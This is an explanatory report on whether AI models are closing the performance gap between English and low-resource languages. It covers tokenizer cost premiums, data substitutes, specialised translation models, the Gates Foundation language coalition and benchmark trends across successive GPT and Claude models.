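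In *Inherited Weights*, Câmara (2026) counted the tokens in 27 articles of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights in 31 languages. The table compares the counts from OpenAI's tokenizers for GPT-4 and GPT-4o, with English set to 1. GPT-5 uses the same tokenizer as GPT-4o.

| Language | GPT-4 tokenizer (2023) | GPT-4o tokenizer (2024) |
|---|---|---|
| Swahili | 1.98 | 1.42 |
| Hindi | 5.41 | 1.53 |
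| Guarani (Paraguay) | 2.53 | 2.11 |
| Tamil | 9.55 | 2.31 |
| Yoruba (Nigeria) | 4.63 | 3.14 |
| Amharic (Ethiopia) | 9.99 | 6.76 |

Câmara founded a company that develops language models and has an interest in the result, but the texts and tokenizers are public, so anyone can repeat the count. *The Indic Token Tax in 2026* (2026) found almost the same ratios for Hindi, 4.78 and 1.57, using a different set of sentences.

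The newer tokenizer reduced the number of tokens relative to English for every language in the table, but by very different amounts. The ratio fell by about three-quarters for Tamil and only about a third for Amharic, although the two started almost level. Script does not fully explain these differences. Yoruba uses Latin letters, with accents that mark tone, yet in *Measuring the Tokenization Premium* (2026) it had a higher ratio on GPT-4o's tokenizer than Hindi, Bengali, Tamil or Arabic.

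The worst cases are scripts that barely appear on the web. *The Digital Afterlife of Empires* (2026) compared 45 scripts on translations of the same texts. The median script cost 8.6 times as much as Latin, and Limbu, used in Nepal and north-eastern India, cost 31.7 times as much. For 12 of the 45 scripts, the researchers could not extract any paragraphs from Wikipedia.

Comparisons like these depend on whether cost is measured per character or for the same content. Burkert and colleagues found that Chinese, Japanese and Korean cost 2.5 to 4.7 times as much as English per character. But a Chinese character carries much more meaning than a Latin letter, so a Chinese text needs fewer characters. Câmara found that the same document costs only 1.13 times as much in Chinese as in English on GPT-4o's tokenizer, and less than in English on the tokenizer of the Chinese company DeepSeek. For most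 other languages, cost per character is only slightly misleading. *Defragmenting Language Models* (2026) found that almost all the languages it examined need between 0.9 and 1.3 times as many characters as English for the same content. Cost per character also works well for comparing tokenizers on one language. Burkert and colleagues found that the same Khmer text can cost about six times as much with one provider's tokenizer as with another's.

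Counting tokens per word causes a different distortion. *The African Language Tax* (Somide, 2026) found that, on GPT-5's tokenizer, Yoruba uses 1.85 times as many tokens per word as English and Zulu uses 2.26 times as many. Câmara's token counts for the same document in each language reverse that order, with Yoruba at 3.14 times English and Zulu at 1.62. Zulu packs a lot of meaning into long words, while Yoruba uses many short ones, so tokens per word overstates how many tokens Zulu needs to express the same content and understates how many Yoruba needs. The two studies also used different texts, which may explain part of the discrepancy.

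Even for the same document, the ratio of tokens in another language to tokens in English can mislead if the tokenizer also splits English into many tokens. On the latest Claude tokenizer, French needs 1.45 times as many tokens as English, which is an ordinary ratio. But *The Invisible Language Tax* (2026) found that the French test text came to 122,000 tokens on that tokenizer and 71,000 on one from the French company Mistral. The price of a whole document is therefore a more useful comparison for buyers.

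Somide estimated what the penalty means for a business that handles a million queries a month, each with about 1,000 words in and 1,000 words out. At GPT-5's prices, the service would cost about $183,000 a year in English and $1.35 million in Amharic. These figures assume equal word counts in both languages. Using Câmara's ratio for the same document, the Amharic bill would be nearer $1.2 million. On Gemma 4, Google's family of smaller open models, Somide put the Amharic bill at $49,500, because the tokens are cheaper and the vocabulary covers Ethiopic script much better. High token counts therefore push Amharic services towards less capable models, but don't shut Amharic speakers out of AI.

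Price probably limits use less than one would expect from the token counts. Most individuals use free chatbots or pay a flat subscription, so they don't pay per token, although they may get slower replies and reach usage limits sooner. The companies and public bodies that build services bear most of the cost. It may well stop some of them from launching a service in Amharic or N'Ko, a West African script that costs almost nine times as much as English even on Gemma 4, but none of these studies measured how many.

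### Does low use lead to less data?

The claim that low use leaves the next model with less training data has the least evidence. Khanna and Li argue that poor performance discourages people from writing in their language online, which reduces the text available for training. But their data come from a single period, and they acknowledge they cannot tell whether the gaps are widening. The switch to English in the Copilot chats suggests that developers lose potential data, because a conversation in English teaches a model nothing about Hausa. But chats are private and don't add to the web text that developers use for pretraining.

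The shortage is also much older than chatbots, and its causes, such as the dominance of English on the Philippine internet, will persist whether or not AI adds to them. Proponents of the divergence view therefore need this part of the loop to argue that the gap will widen, but not to argue that it will stay open.

### Improvement in languages nobody targeted

General-purpose models have kept getting better in languages that few developers seem to have singled out. Burkert and colleagues tested 53 models released between May 2024 and June 2026 and found that translation quality closely follows a language's share of the web, but that the penalty for low-resource languages is shrinking with successive releases. Their bottom tier includes Kinyarwanda, Tigrinya and Fijian, none of which gets dedicated post-training from every major developer. Some of the progress may still be deliberate, as they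 note that some developers invest in particular low-resource languages while others leave out data in such languages entirely. Peppin and colleagues complain that few companies disclose which languages they support.

If much of the improvement is untargeted, neglect may lead less reliably to weak models. A model can get better at Kinyarwanda through general improvement, without more Kinyarwanda users, revenue or text. The loop could even reverse. If people switch to their own language once a model is good enough, and there is some sign of this in the Copilot data, untargeted progress could bring in the users who make a language worth investing in. The unequal supply of text, the higher token counts and developers' preference for large markets would remain, but they would do less damage.

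Supporters of the divergence view reply that a model can improve in Kinyarwanda without matching its performance in English. They would expect the gap to narrow on older tests, such as translating single sentences, but to reopen with each ability that post-training adds mostly in English, such as carrying out long tasks as an agent.

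## The case that it depends on the language and on who pays

Supporters of the conditional view expect outcomes to differ by language, rather than a general convergence or divergence. They think AI performance in perhaps one or two hundred languages will come close to its performance in English while thousands of others will not, and that deliberate investment will decide which languages do.

AI that worked only in the 200 most used languages would leave out most languages but still reach most people. *Omnilingual MT* (Alastruey, Bafna and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that 88% of the world's population speaks one of those 200 as a first or second language. The other 12% are about a billion people. Many of the 88%, such as a Bissa speaker in Burkina Faso who learned French at school, would have to use their second language.

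Public spending can make up for some missing web text. Maltese, for example, scores higher than its share of the web would predict, probably because the European Union pays to translate its laws into its official languages.

### What can replace missing web text

The most direct substitute is to pay people to speak or translate. According to ABC News' *Gates Foundation launches coalition for more representative language data sets for AI* (2026), Google is funding Project Vaani, which aims to collect more than 150,000 hours of speech across every district of India. People speak roughly 9,000 words an hour, so full transcripts would contain more than a billion words. Recordings also capture dialects that people rarely write down. But India has nearly 800 districts, so the average is only about 190 hours per district. A text model also can't use a recording until someone transcribes it.

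Commissioned translation produces much less text. For the MeDLEy collection, researchers at Meta wrote 605 paragraphs, about 34,000 words in English, to cover 61 grammatical features that languages may express. Professional translators then translated them into 109 low-resource languages. Each language therefore gets less than 1% of the 5 million words that Zamir and colleagues consider the minimum. MeDLEy works as seed data, because a few thousand good sentences can train a system to translate from the language into English reasonably well, and that system can then help produce more training data.

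Good translators are also hard to find, however much a project pays. In many small-language communities, the older people who speak the language best know the national language but not English, while younger people who know English speak the community's language less well. Meta therefore let translators work from any of eight major languages, so that a speaker of K'iche', a Mayan language of Guatemala, could work from Spanish, for example.

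Dictionaries exist for far more languages. PanLex, which merges dictionaries into one format, has at least 1,000 entries for 1,012 languages and at least one entry for more than 6,000. But a word list contains no grammar and doesn't show which meaning of a word fits a given sentence. The Bible has full sentences, and its numbered verses make translations easy to match up, so it is the main source of translated text for over a thousand languages. A model that learns to write from it will sound old-fashioned and formal, and will know few words for modern life.

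Developers can make synthetic training text for a language, but the amount depends on how much real text the language has. In back-translation, a developer takes real sentences in, say, Wolof, a language of Senegal, and has a model translate them into English. The developer then trains the new model to translate the machine's English into the original Wolof. Any translation errors are in the input, and the model learns to produce sentences that a person wrote. Meta's team produced about 400 million sentence pairs in some 2,000 languages, mostly this way, and kept about 230 million after filtering. The roughly 1,300 languages in its very-low-resource group had about 15,000 pairs each.

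Back-translation needs real text to start from and a translation model that already has some ability in the language. It can also displace better data. In Meta's tests with a small model, the lowest-resource languages did best when back-translated text made up 10–20% of the training data, and scores fell at higher shares. Better-documented languages kept improving up to 75%, the highest share tested.

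Finally, developers can build smaller, more specialized models. In a model of fixed size, adding languages tends to lower performance in each one, an effect researchers call the curse of multilinguality. A model that only translates, or that serves one region, can give each language more of its capacity. But a translation model can't tutor a pupil or write software, so its users need another system to benefit from advances at the frontier.

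### One translation system for 1,600 languages

Omnilingual MT (OMT) uses all of these substitutes. Meta's team started from its open model Llama 3 and enlarged the tokenizer's vocabulary to cover rare scripts better. They then continued pretraining on Common Crawl text in more than 2,000 languages (at most 50,000 documents per language), Bible translations, PanLex, back-translated text and 1.4 million sentence pairs from outside partners. Finally, they post-trained the model on translation examples, including MeDLEy. The main version has 8 billion parameters.

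The table compares it with larger general-purpose open models on translation out of English. The scores are ChrF++, which measures from 0 to 100 how closely a translation's words and sequences of letters match those of a human translation. Alastruey and colleagues grouped the languages by the number of translated sentences or documents available for training.

| Model | Parameters | High (over 50 million) | Low (40,000 to 1 million) | Very low (1,000 to 40,000) | Almost none (under 1,000) |
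|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OMT | 8 billion | 60.7 | 30.8 | 18.8 | 12.6 |
| Gemma 3 | 27 billion | 62.6 | 24.0 | 14.8 | 11.6 |
| Llama 3 | 70 billion | 60.2 | 23.7 | 16.2 | 14.3 |
| GPT-OSS | 120 billion | 63.6 | 26.0 | 16.0 | 13.4 |

As the conditional view predicts, OMT's advantage is in the two middle groups, where Meta had gathered some data. For languages with almost no data, the much larger Llama 3 did slightly better, though scores for this group are very low overall. Some of these languages do well anyway, and Alastruey and colleagues suspect that they are close relatives of well-documented ones.

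The comparison doesn't include any closed frontier model, so it can't show that a small specialised system beats the best general ones. But human raters confirmed OMT's advantage over open rivals, scoring it higher than the strongest competing system in 44 of 57 language pairs. Its average score was 3.38 out of 5, against 2.67. The largest improvement was in translating from better-documented languages into low-resource ones, where the average rose from 1.61 to 2.99. Alastruey and colleagues say the overall change was from "useless" to "useful" for many pairs, and reserve "really good" for a score of 4. For three pairs, including Spanish into Tzotzil, a Mayan language of Mexico, most translations by both systems got the lowest possible score.

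A shared base like this also makes later improvements easier. Focused training on 20 of the languages that OMT handled worst raised its score for translating into them from 24.1 to 28.9. Ordinary Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters started at 9.4. With the same training and a system that looked up similar translations as examples, it reached 20.1, still below OMT's score before the extra training. OMT did better partly because it had already seen much of this data in pretraining. Still, a university or language community with a modest collection of translations would do better to start from OMT than from a general model of the same size.

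### Understanding a language and writing it

The 1,600 languages are those that OMT can translate from at better than chance. It translates from far fewer well enough to be useful. To estimate how many, Alastruey and colleagues had OMT translate the Gospel of John into English from 1,560 languages, then used an automatic measure to predict how human raters would score the results.

A translation counts as "passable" if its predicted score is at least 2.5 out of 5, meaning that it conveys the core meaning of most sentences, and as "good" if the score is at least 3.5. OMT extended coverage from the 200 languages of NLLB-200, Meta's earlier system, to 1,600. This doubled the number of languages with passable translation, from 221 to about 440, but the number with good translation stayed at about 130. That fits a dividing line somewhere between one and two hundred languages, at least for translation.

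Writing in these languages is harder than understanding them. When the test was reversed to translate from English, every competing system's output was close to random outside the best 300 to 400 languages, while OMT's was better than random for about 1,200. That is a low bar, and no automatic measure can show whether a sentence in a rare language is grammatical or natural. OMT had also trained on other books of the Bible, so the test probably overstates how well it would write about subjects such as crop prices.

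*ChiKhaPo* (Chang and Bafna, 2025) tested the difference between understanding and writing single words in a larger set of languages. The simplest of its eight tasks covers 2,746 languages. A model translates words into English to test understanding and from English to test production. Software checks the answers against existing dictionaries and accepts variants such as plurals. The table shows the percentage of words that Llama 3.1, with 8 billion parameters, got right.

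| Language | Into English (understanding) | Out of English (producing) |
|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 50.0 | 62.1 |
| Sindhi (Pakistan) | 33.3 | 18.8 |
| Somali | 11.6 | 6.5 |
| Chichewa (Malawi) | 9.7 | 4.0 |
| Mossi (Burkina Faso) | 5.4 | 0.3 |
| Average of 2,746 languages | 14.0 | 3.6 |

Even in Spanish the model got only half the words right, probably because a word on its own often has several meanings and the dictionaries don't list every valid translation. A score of 14% is therefore less bad than it looks. The dictionaries, mostly from PanLex, are also unreliable for many languages. The scoring accepts synonyms in English but not in other languages, which makes models look somewhat better at understanding a language than at producing it. On the other hand, the test doesn't measure grammar, so it overstates how well a model can write. Still, in the roughly 200 languages where Chang and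 Bafna could compare them, word scores correlated closely with the quality of whole-sentence translation, at 0.87 into English and 0.77 out of it.

All six models in the study are small, with at most 13 billion parameters, and at least two years old, so their scores are weak evidence about today's frontier models. The pattern looks more durable, because Meta's team found it in 2026 in open models of up to 120 billion parameters. It also matches the translation failures that Bafna and colleagues traced to the last step, when the model puts a concept into words. Niyati Bafna worked on all three studies, but they used different tests and largely different models.

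Chang and Bafna also found that, after the direction of translation, the strongest predictor of a language's score was whether the model's developers officially supported the language, slightly ahead of how many Wikipedia pages it has. The estimates are too uncertain to rank the two, and developers tend to support languages that have more text. Still, the result fits the idea that developers' choices matter as well as the supply of text.

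A model may understand questions in a language but write poor answers in it. A Somali-speaking farmer could describe a sick goat well enough for a model to understand, then get advice in poor Somali or in English. Translating into English and back, the fallback for languages with little text, fails at the same step, when the answer is translated back.

### A small model with balanced languages

Most developers let the supply of text largely determine how much of each language goes into a model's training data. Cohere instead gave low-resource languages more weight than their share of the data when it trained a 3.35-billion-parameter model on 70 languages, described in *Tiny Aya* (Salamanca, Abagyan and colleagues, 2026). It did the same for the tokenizer, with extra weighting for groups of languages that share a family and a script. As a result, the tokenizer splits Khmer, Telugu and Ethiopic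 text into fewer tokens than those of similar models do. The high token counts for Amharic, which is written in Ethiopic script, are therefore partly a design choice.

For post-training, Cohere had to make most of the examples in smaller languages itself:

1. A machine translation system translated existing questions and, where they were good enough, the answers.
2. For some conversations, another model rewrote the translated questions to remove stilted phrasing, add local references or make them harder. Translators call such phrasing "translationese".
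3. For questions that needed new answers, three larger models each wrote one in the target language.
4. One of the three, Cohere's Command A, combined the best parts of their answers into one.

This pipeline can produce examples in any language that the larger models write well, but combining the three models' answers won't produce good Wolof if none of them writes it well.

The table compares the result with those of similar-sized models. The maths test consists of primary-school word problems in 35 languages. For the open-ended test, GPT-4.1 graded responses in 66 languages.

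| Model | Maths, all languages | Maths, African languages | Open-ended answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny Aya | 52.8 | 39.2 | 86.9 |
| Gemma 3 (4 billion parameters) | 55.4 | 17.6 | 77.6 |
| Qwen 3 (4 billion) | 60.9 | 6.3 | 67.3 |
| Qwen 3.5 (4 billion) | 62.5 | 20.9 | 81.1 |

Balancing had a drawback, as Tiny Aya had the lowest overall maths score of the four models, about 10 points below Qwen 3.5. In African languages it scored almost twice as high as Qwen 3.5, and its scores varied much less between languages. The maths results are more reliable than the model-graded ones, because native speakers had checked the translations, while a model may misgrade answers in low-resource languages. However, Salamanca and colleagues switched off the step-by-step reasoning that newer Qwen models can do. A score of 39% on primary-school problems is also too low for a pupil to rely on.

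A developer's choices can change the results quickly. Alibaba extended official support from 119 languages to 201 between the two Qwen models, and maths scores in African languages more than tripled. Other improvements in the newer model probably contributed too.

The attention developers give a language affects safety as well as quality. When Salamanca and colleagues sent harmful requests in Swahili, Tiny Aya responded safely to 94% of them, while Qwen 3 gave unusable answers to 91% and unsafe answers to 7%. The researchers found that their models were safest in languages where the post-training data included safe examples.

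Tiny Aya is cheap enough for others to copy. Post-training each regional version took less than a day on 16 specialised chips, and a compressed version runs offline on a four-year-old iPhone at about 10 tokens a second. But its 70 languages include only ten from sub-Saharan Africa and no indigenous languages of the Americas. Which languages benefit from balancing still depends on which ones the developer chooses to include.

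### The coalition convened by the Gates Foundation

In September 2026 a group of companies, charities and governments promised to make that list much longer. The Gates Foundation's *Global organizations announce five-year goal to help more than 3 billion people* (2026) names 60 signatories, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and the OpenAI Foundation. The signatories also include the World Bank, Senegal's telecommunications ministry, and groups that already collect data, such as Masakhane in Africa and AI4Bharat in India. Meta and Cohere are not signatories.

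The Gates Foundation's *Ensuring AI speaks everyone's language*, the text of the joint commitment, sets a goal that within five years an estimated 3.4 billion people who speak underrepresented languages will be able to use AI "in their own language and voice". The signatories plan to build openly licensed datasets, create tests to track progress, turn the data into working tools, and protect privacy and consent. The text presents this as a matter of will: "The barrier is no longer the technology".

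Meta's results support that claim for the larger low-resource languages, where more data clearly helps. The claim is weaker for languages with a few thousand speakers, who could hardly produce the millions of words that current methods need. Those languages would probably need models that learn from much less text, which would be a technological advance.

Mark Suzman, the foundation's chief executive, told the Associated Press that the coalition's governance was still under discussion and that a secretariat would track each signatory's commitments, ABC News reported. Two of the coalition's aims are also in tension, because open licences let any company use a dataset, while some communities want to control who does. Mozilla Data Collective is another signatory. Its head, E.M. Lewis-Jong, calls training on text scraped from the web the industry's "original sin" and wants communities to share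 data on their own terms.

### What would count as success

A chatbot that replies in clumsy Hausa would arguably meet the goal as worded, because people would be "able to use" it. Elsewhere, the commitment sets a better standard, that AI should work well enough for speakers "to accomplish what matters to them". Researchers could test this by giving native speakers a set of tasks, such as understanding a prescription or applying for a benefit, and counting how many finish without switching languages. Running the same test in English would show how large the remaining gap is.

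A good average score would not be enough for some uses. A report by the foundation warns that a model could translate a pregnant Malawian woman's statement that her water has broken as "thrown away water". A system that conveys the core meaning of most sentences would pass Meta's lower threshold and still be dangerous in a maternity clinic.

Judging success by the number of people reached also directs money towards big languages. In the 2020 classification by Joshi and colleagues, the four lowest classes have about 3.4 billion speakers, the same as the coalition's figure, though the match may be a coincidence. Of those speakers, 1.4 billion speak 47 languages, while another billion speak 2,191. A coalition that wants to reach as many people as possible will start with the 47, and though it could do a great deal of good, it may never find it worthwhile to cover most of the 2,191.

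The main objection to the coalition is that pledges don't by themselves produce data. Its announcement gives no budget, no list of languages and no amount of text or speech that anyone has promised to collect. A secretariat that tracks commitments can tell whether signatories did what they said, but not whether models got better. Public money may also be scarce. *Bill Gates pushes for 'smart use' of AI* (Pollard, 2026) reported that 26 of the 34 wealthiest countries cut development aid last year. The foundation has committed $1 billion to AI projects in health, education and farming, but it's unclear how much will go to language data. Even one of the signatories, the Coalition on Digital Impact (CODI, 2026), warned that scale matters only if follow-through matches it, and called on developers to test their systems in low-resource languages.

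A pledge could still help by getting companies to use data that already exists. Several signatories build frontier models, and Elizabeth Kelly, Anthropic's head of beneficial deployments, admitted that the company's products "lag in many African languages in particular". If signatories train their next models on open datasets and publish scores for each language, speakers of those languages could benefit well before any new data collection is finished. The coalition has given itself a year to settle its structure. If it has named its languages and published baseline scores for them by September 2027, outsiders will be able to check in 2031 whether it met its goal.

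## Has the gap narrowed from one model to the next?

On most tests that companies or researchers have run on several generations of models, the language gap is much smaller than it was in 2023. But it shrank in jumps, and far more for some companies' models than for others. On one test, it widened before it narrowed.

The table gives the published history for Swahili and Yoruba, with each model's score shown as a percentage of its own score in English. The figures for OpenAI's models come from the *GPT-4o System Card* (2024), which reports results on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions. The figures for Claude come from Anthropic's developer pages, most recently *Multilingual support*, and use either MMLU, a multiple-choice test of school and professional knowledge, or Global-MMLU, a version of it in 42 languages.

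| Model | Released | Test | Swahili, % of English score | Yoruba, % of English score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | March 2023 | ARC-Easy | 77.3 | 34.0 |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | ARC-Easy | 93.1 | 35.3 |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | ARC-Easy | 91.2 | 69.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (v2) | October 2024 | MMLU | 83.9 | 64.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | MMLU | 89.2 | 76.7 |
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | MMLU | 89.5 | 78.9 |
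| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | Global-MMLU | 99.2 | 98.5 |

### From GPT-3.5 to GPT-4o

OpenAI worked with outside researchers and fluent speakers to test its models in Amharic, Hausa, Northern Sotho, Swahili and Yoruba. On ARC-Easy, GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 80.3% in English, 27.3% in Yoruba and 6.1% in Amharic. GPT-4o scored 94.8%, 65.8% and 71.4%. (OpenAI's text credits the jump from 6.1% to 71.4% to Hausa, but the table beside it gives those scores for Amharic.)

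Most ARC questions offer four answers, so blind guessing would score about 25%. GPT-3.5 Turbo's 6.1% is far below that, probably because it often failed to give a usable answer. Some of the improvement in Amharic may therefore come from answering in the expected form rather than knowing more science.

Averaging the five African languages gives a clearer view of the sequence:

| Model | English | Average of five languages | Difference in points | Ratio of error rates | Odds ratio |
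|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 80.3 | 29.7 | 50.6 | 3.6 | 9.6 |
| GPT-4 | 89.7 | 40.3 | 49.4 | 5.8 | 12.9 |
| GPT-4o | 94.8 | 73.8 | 21.0 | 5.0 | 6.5 |

GPT-4 was much more capable than GPT-3.5 Turbo, but the gap in points with English hardly changed. Scores rose a lot in Swahili, but in Amharic they rose only to about the level of guessing, and Hausa, Northern Sotho and Yoruba gained less than five points each. GPT-4o then more than halved the gap in points. Measured as a ratio of error rates, however, the gap was wider with GPT-4o than with GPT-3.5 Turbo, because GPT-4o made so few mistakes in English.

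OpenAI also translated TruthfulQA, a test of questions that people often get wrong because of common misconceptions. The average gap between English and the other languages went from 23 points with GPT-3.5 Turbo to 36 with GPT-4 and back to 24 with GPT-4o. It grew with GPT-4 because English scores rose by 28 points and scores in the other languages rose by less. OpenAI writes that GPT-4o narrows the gap in every language on both tests. Compared with GPT-4, that is true except for Swahili on ARC-Easy, where the gap grew from 6.2 to 8.3 points. Compared with GPT-3.5 Turbo, the TruthfulQA gap grew from 13.6 to 17.0 points in Swahili and from 25.3 to 30.3 in Yoruba.

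A third test, Uhura-Eval, consists of reading questions that the researchers wrote with speakers of Amharic, Hausa and Yoruba, so it does not depend on translation from English. GPT-4o roughly doubled GPT-3.5 Turbo's scores, for example from 28.3% to 60.5% in Yoruba. There is no English version, so the test can show progress in these languages but not whether the gap with English has narrowed. It is also small, with only 77 questions in Amharic, where GPT-4o answered two more correctly than GPT-4.

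### Claude from 2024 to 2026

The record for Claude is longer and shows a larger change. An earlier version of the same page, Anthropic's *Multilingual Support*, gives raw scores for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which answered 90.1% of questions correctly in English, 75.6% in Swahili and 58.5% in Yoruba. The model made about four times as many mistakes in Yoruba as in English.

For Fable 5.2, Anthropic's most capable public model, the page gives only percentages of the English score. If that score is between 92% and 95%, about where leading models score on this test, Fable 5.2 makes 1.2 to 1.3 times as many mistakes in Yoruba as in English. The gap would then have narrowed on this measure, the strictest, as well as in points, which was not the case for GPT-4o. But both scores are so close to the maximum that the test can show little further improvement.

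Anthropic's testing changed in three ways between the first and last figures. It switched from MMLU questions professionally translated into 14 languages to Global-MMLU. It also switched from having the model write out its steps before answering to "adaptive thinking" at the highest setting, which lets the model decide how long to reason. And the 2026 scores leave out questions that safety filters blocked or the model did not answer, up to 1.7% of the questions for any one score. That can exceed the 1.5% by which Fable 5.2 falls short of a perfect score in Yoruba, so the order of its languages means very little. These changes could not have produced a rise from 64.9% to 98.5% on their own, but they mean the rise doesn't cleanly measure how much the models improved.

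Not every new model narrowed the gap. Claude Sonnet 4 came out three months after Sonnet 3.7 and scored slightly lower relative to English in Yoruba (76.4%, down from 76.7%), Swahili (87.1%, down from 89.2%) and even German (94.7%, down from 96.2%).

The cleanest comparison in Anthropic's data is between models of different sizes and prices on the same test with the same settings. Haiku is the smallest and cheapest current model. The last column shows its 2024 predecessor on the older version of the test.

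| Language | Fable 5.2 | Opus 5.5 | Sonnet 5.5 | Haiku 5.5 | Haiku 3.5 (2024) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 99.8 | 99.3 | 99.0 | 98.1 | 94.6 |
| Hindi | 99.4 | 99.2 | 98.5 | 96.6 | 80.1 |
| Swahili | 99.2 | 98.3 | 96.9 | 94.0 | 64.7 |
| Yoruba | 98.5 | 96.3 | 93.6 | 87.0 | 46.1 |

Relative to English, Haiku 5.5 scores less than 2 points below Fable 5.2 in Spanish, but more than 11 points below it in Yoruba. A clinic or school in Nigeria that builds a service on a model will usually pick a cheap one, so its users face a gap closer to Haiku's than to Fable's. However, Haiku 5.5 does better in Yoruba than Opus 4, Anthropic's flagship in May 2025, so Yoruba performance that once required the most expensive model was available in the cheapest one within about a year and a half.

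Companies now track the language gap more closely. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 4.6, released with the model in February, was the company's first to assess the gap between English and low-resource languages separately. It used Global-MMLU and MILU, a test in Indian languages. One reason to add tests is that leading models were scoring almost the same on the old one, the multilingual version of MMLU. Six models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all scored between 89.3% and 91.8%, and Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.2 points below the model it replaced. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, from July, adds INCLUDE, which uses exam questions from the places where people speak each language.

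### A daily monitor of up to 200 languages

All the Claude figures cover the same 15 languages, and even the least documented of them, Yoruba, has tens of millions of speakers. *The AI Language Proficiency Monitor* (Pomerenke, Nothnagel and Ostermann, 2025) presents the most ambitious broader project, a public leaderboard built at Germany's development ministry, its development agency and its national AI research centre. The leaderboard automatically tests the newest popular models every day.

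The monitor combines translation, sorting sentences by topic, MMLU, ARC, school maths and TruthfulQA, and covers between 100 and 200 languages depending on the task. It uses human translations of the tests where they exist, and Google's translation software for the rest of the 100 most spoken languages. Each model's Language Proficiency Score is the average of its rescaled results on all the tasks. In July 2025, scores were highest in English and also high in French, Spanish, Portuguese and German, but low in Swahili despite its many speakers. Google's models scored highest.

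The leaderboard also plots results for high-resource and low-resource languages over time, but its figures are too rough to show much about whether the gap has narrowed. To save money, the team asked each model only ten questions per task and language. A model that would get 70% on the full test can easily get anywhere from 40% to 100% on ten questions. Averages over many languages are steadier, and the leaderboard is useful for spotting languages where every model is weak, but it cannot show whether the gap in, say, Hausa shrank between two releases. The scores are also relative, because the team rescales each task to the range of results it has seen.

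### Translating there and back

M-GATE, which Burkert and colleagues published in August 2026 at the translation company RWS, covers fewer languages in much more depth. It is the best single source on the trend, because the same people ran the same sentences through 53 models from 13 developers. For the translation test, each of the 29 languages other than English goes through the same procedure:

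1. The model translates an English sentence into the language.
2. In a separate request, without access to the original, the same model translates the result back into English.
3. Three small models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, compare the two English sentences and rate from 1 to 5 how much of the meaning survived.

The ratings are then averaged and put on a scale from 0, where the meaning is gone, to 1, where it is all there.

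Burkert and colleagues chose 100 sentences whose meaning is easy to lose. Some contain idioms, hints or exact quantities. In "The composer scored the film in under three weeks", for example, the verb has to come back as writing music. For every sentence except six simple controls, the team wrote down what has to survive, and a plain paraphrase counts as a full success. The hardest sentences were those with two people, where models kept the events but mixed up who had done what. The headline figures use the 50 sentences on which four strong models did worst.

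To check the model judges, three professional linguists rated 300 of the round trips without seeing the judges' ratings. Average human and model ratings had a correlation of 0.78, and agreement was as close for low-resource languages as for high-resource ones. The judges favoured models from their own company by an average of 0.025 points on the five-point scale, which is too little to matter, and most of that came from the Google judge.

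The test's weakness is that nobody checks the intermediate translation. If a model leaves an English word untranslated in a Fijian sentence, the word will still be there after translation back into English, and the score will be too high. A low score also doesn't show whether the model failed to write Fijian or failed to read it. Burkert and colleagues themselves considered the translations into the lowest-resource languages too poor to use as sample text for another of their measurements.

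### What the translation scores show

Across the 29 languages, the average score correlates at 0.86 with the logarithm of a language's Common Crawl share, which accounts for about three-quarters of the variation between languages. Over all the models, German, French and Portuguese average between 0.87 and 0.89, while Fijian averages 0.29, Quechua 0.30 and Guarani 0.31. Maltese is the main exception, averaging about 0.74 with a share as small as Kinyarwanda's.

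Some of the remaining variation probably comes from the languages rather than the models. Finnish, Indonesian, Basque, Fijian, Quechua, Guarani and Tagalog use the same pronoun for "he" and "she", so even a perfect translation can lose information that the English sentence needs. Models may never do as well on this test in those languages as in German, however good they get. The shared pronoun may be why GPT-5.5 scores 0.78 in Finnish and 0.92 in Icelandic, although Finnish has about ten times Icelandic's share of the web.

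From May 2024 to June 2026, the period the models cover, the fitted average rose from 0.33 to 0.51 for the ten low-resource languages and from 0.82 to 0.85 for the high-resource languages. The gap between them fell by almost a third, from 0.49 to 0.34. The improvement is smaller when measured by how far each group falls short of a perfect score, since the low-resource shortfall went from 3.7 times the high-resource one to 3.3 times. Burkert and colleagues acknowledge that part of the narrowing is a ceiling effect, but the low-resource gain is real progress regardless of how the high-resource languages score.

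These averages mix strong and weak models, and few of the models date from before 2025, so comparing one developer's models is more informative. The table averages the published scores by language for some of OpenAI's models.

| Model | Released | Reasoning | Nine high-resource languages | Ten low-resource languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | No | 0.83 | 0.38 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | Yes | 0.88 | 0.66 |
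| GPT-5.1 | November 2025 | No | 0.86 | 0.38 |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | No | 0.87 | 0.63 |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | Yes, high | 0.89 | 0.74 |

The 0.74 in the last row is the best low-resource average of any model in the study, and the gap for OpenAI's models fell from 0.45 to 0.16 in two years. The largest gains came in languages where GPT-4o had scored close to zero. Tigrinya rose from 0.05 to 0.77, Dzongkha from 0.09 to 0.78 and Quechua from 0.07 to 0.64. Fijian, which has about 2,000 pages in Common Crawl, rose from 0.36 to 0.65, while German rose from 0.89 to 0.91.

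Reasoning explains a good part of this. GPT-5.1, run without reasoning, did no better in the low-resource languages than GPT-4o had 18 months earlier. The underlying models have improved since then, as GPT-5.5 scores 0.63 without reasoning. Turning reasoning on adds 0.11 in low-resource languages and only about 0.03 in high-resource ones. In all 27 of Burkert and colleagues' comparisons, a model translated better with reasoning than without it. Reasoning probably has a similar effect on the Claude results over time, since the newest scores use the highest reasoning setting.

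Reasoning is also slower and more expensive, since the model produces many more tokens. A business that turns it off to save money loses little translation quality in German but a lot in Quechua. Across all the models in the study, more expensive runs generally gave better translations (rank correlation 0.71). But price doesn't explain all the differences in quality. GPT-5.4 Mini, a small model, averages 0.65 in the low-resource languages when it reasons, while Claude Haiku 4.5, also small, gets about 0.3 with or without reasoning.

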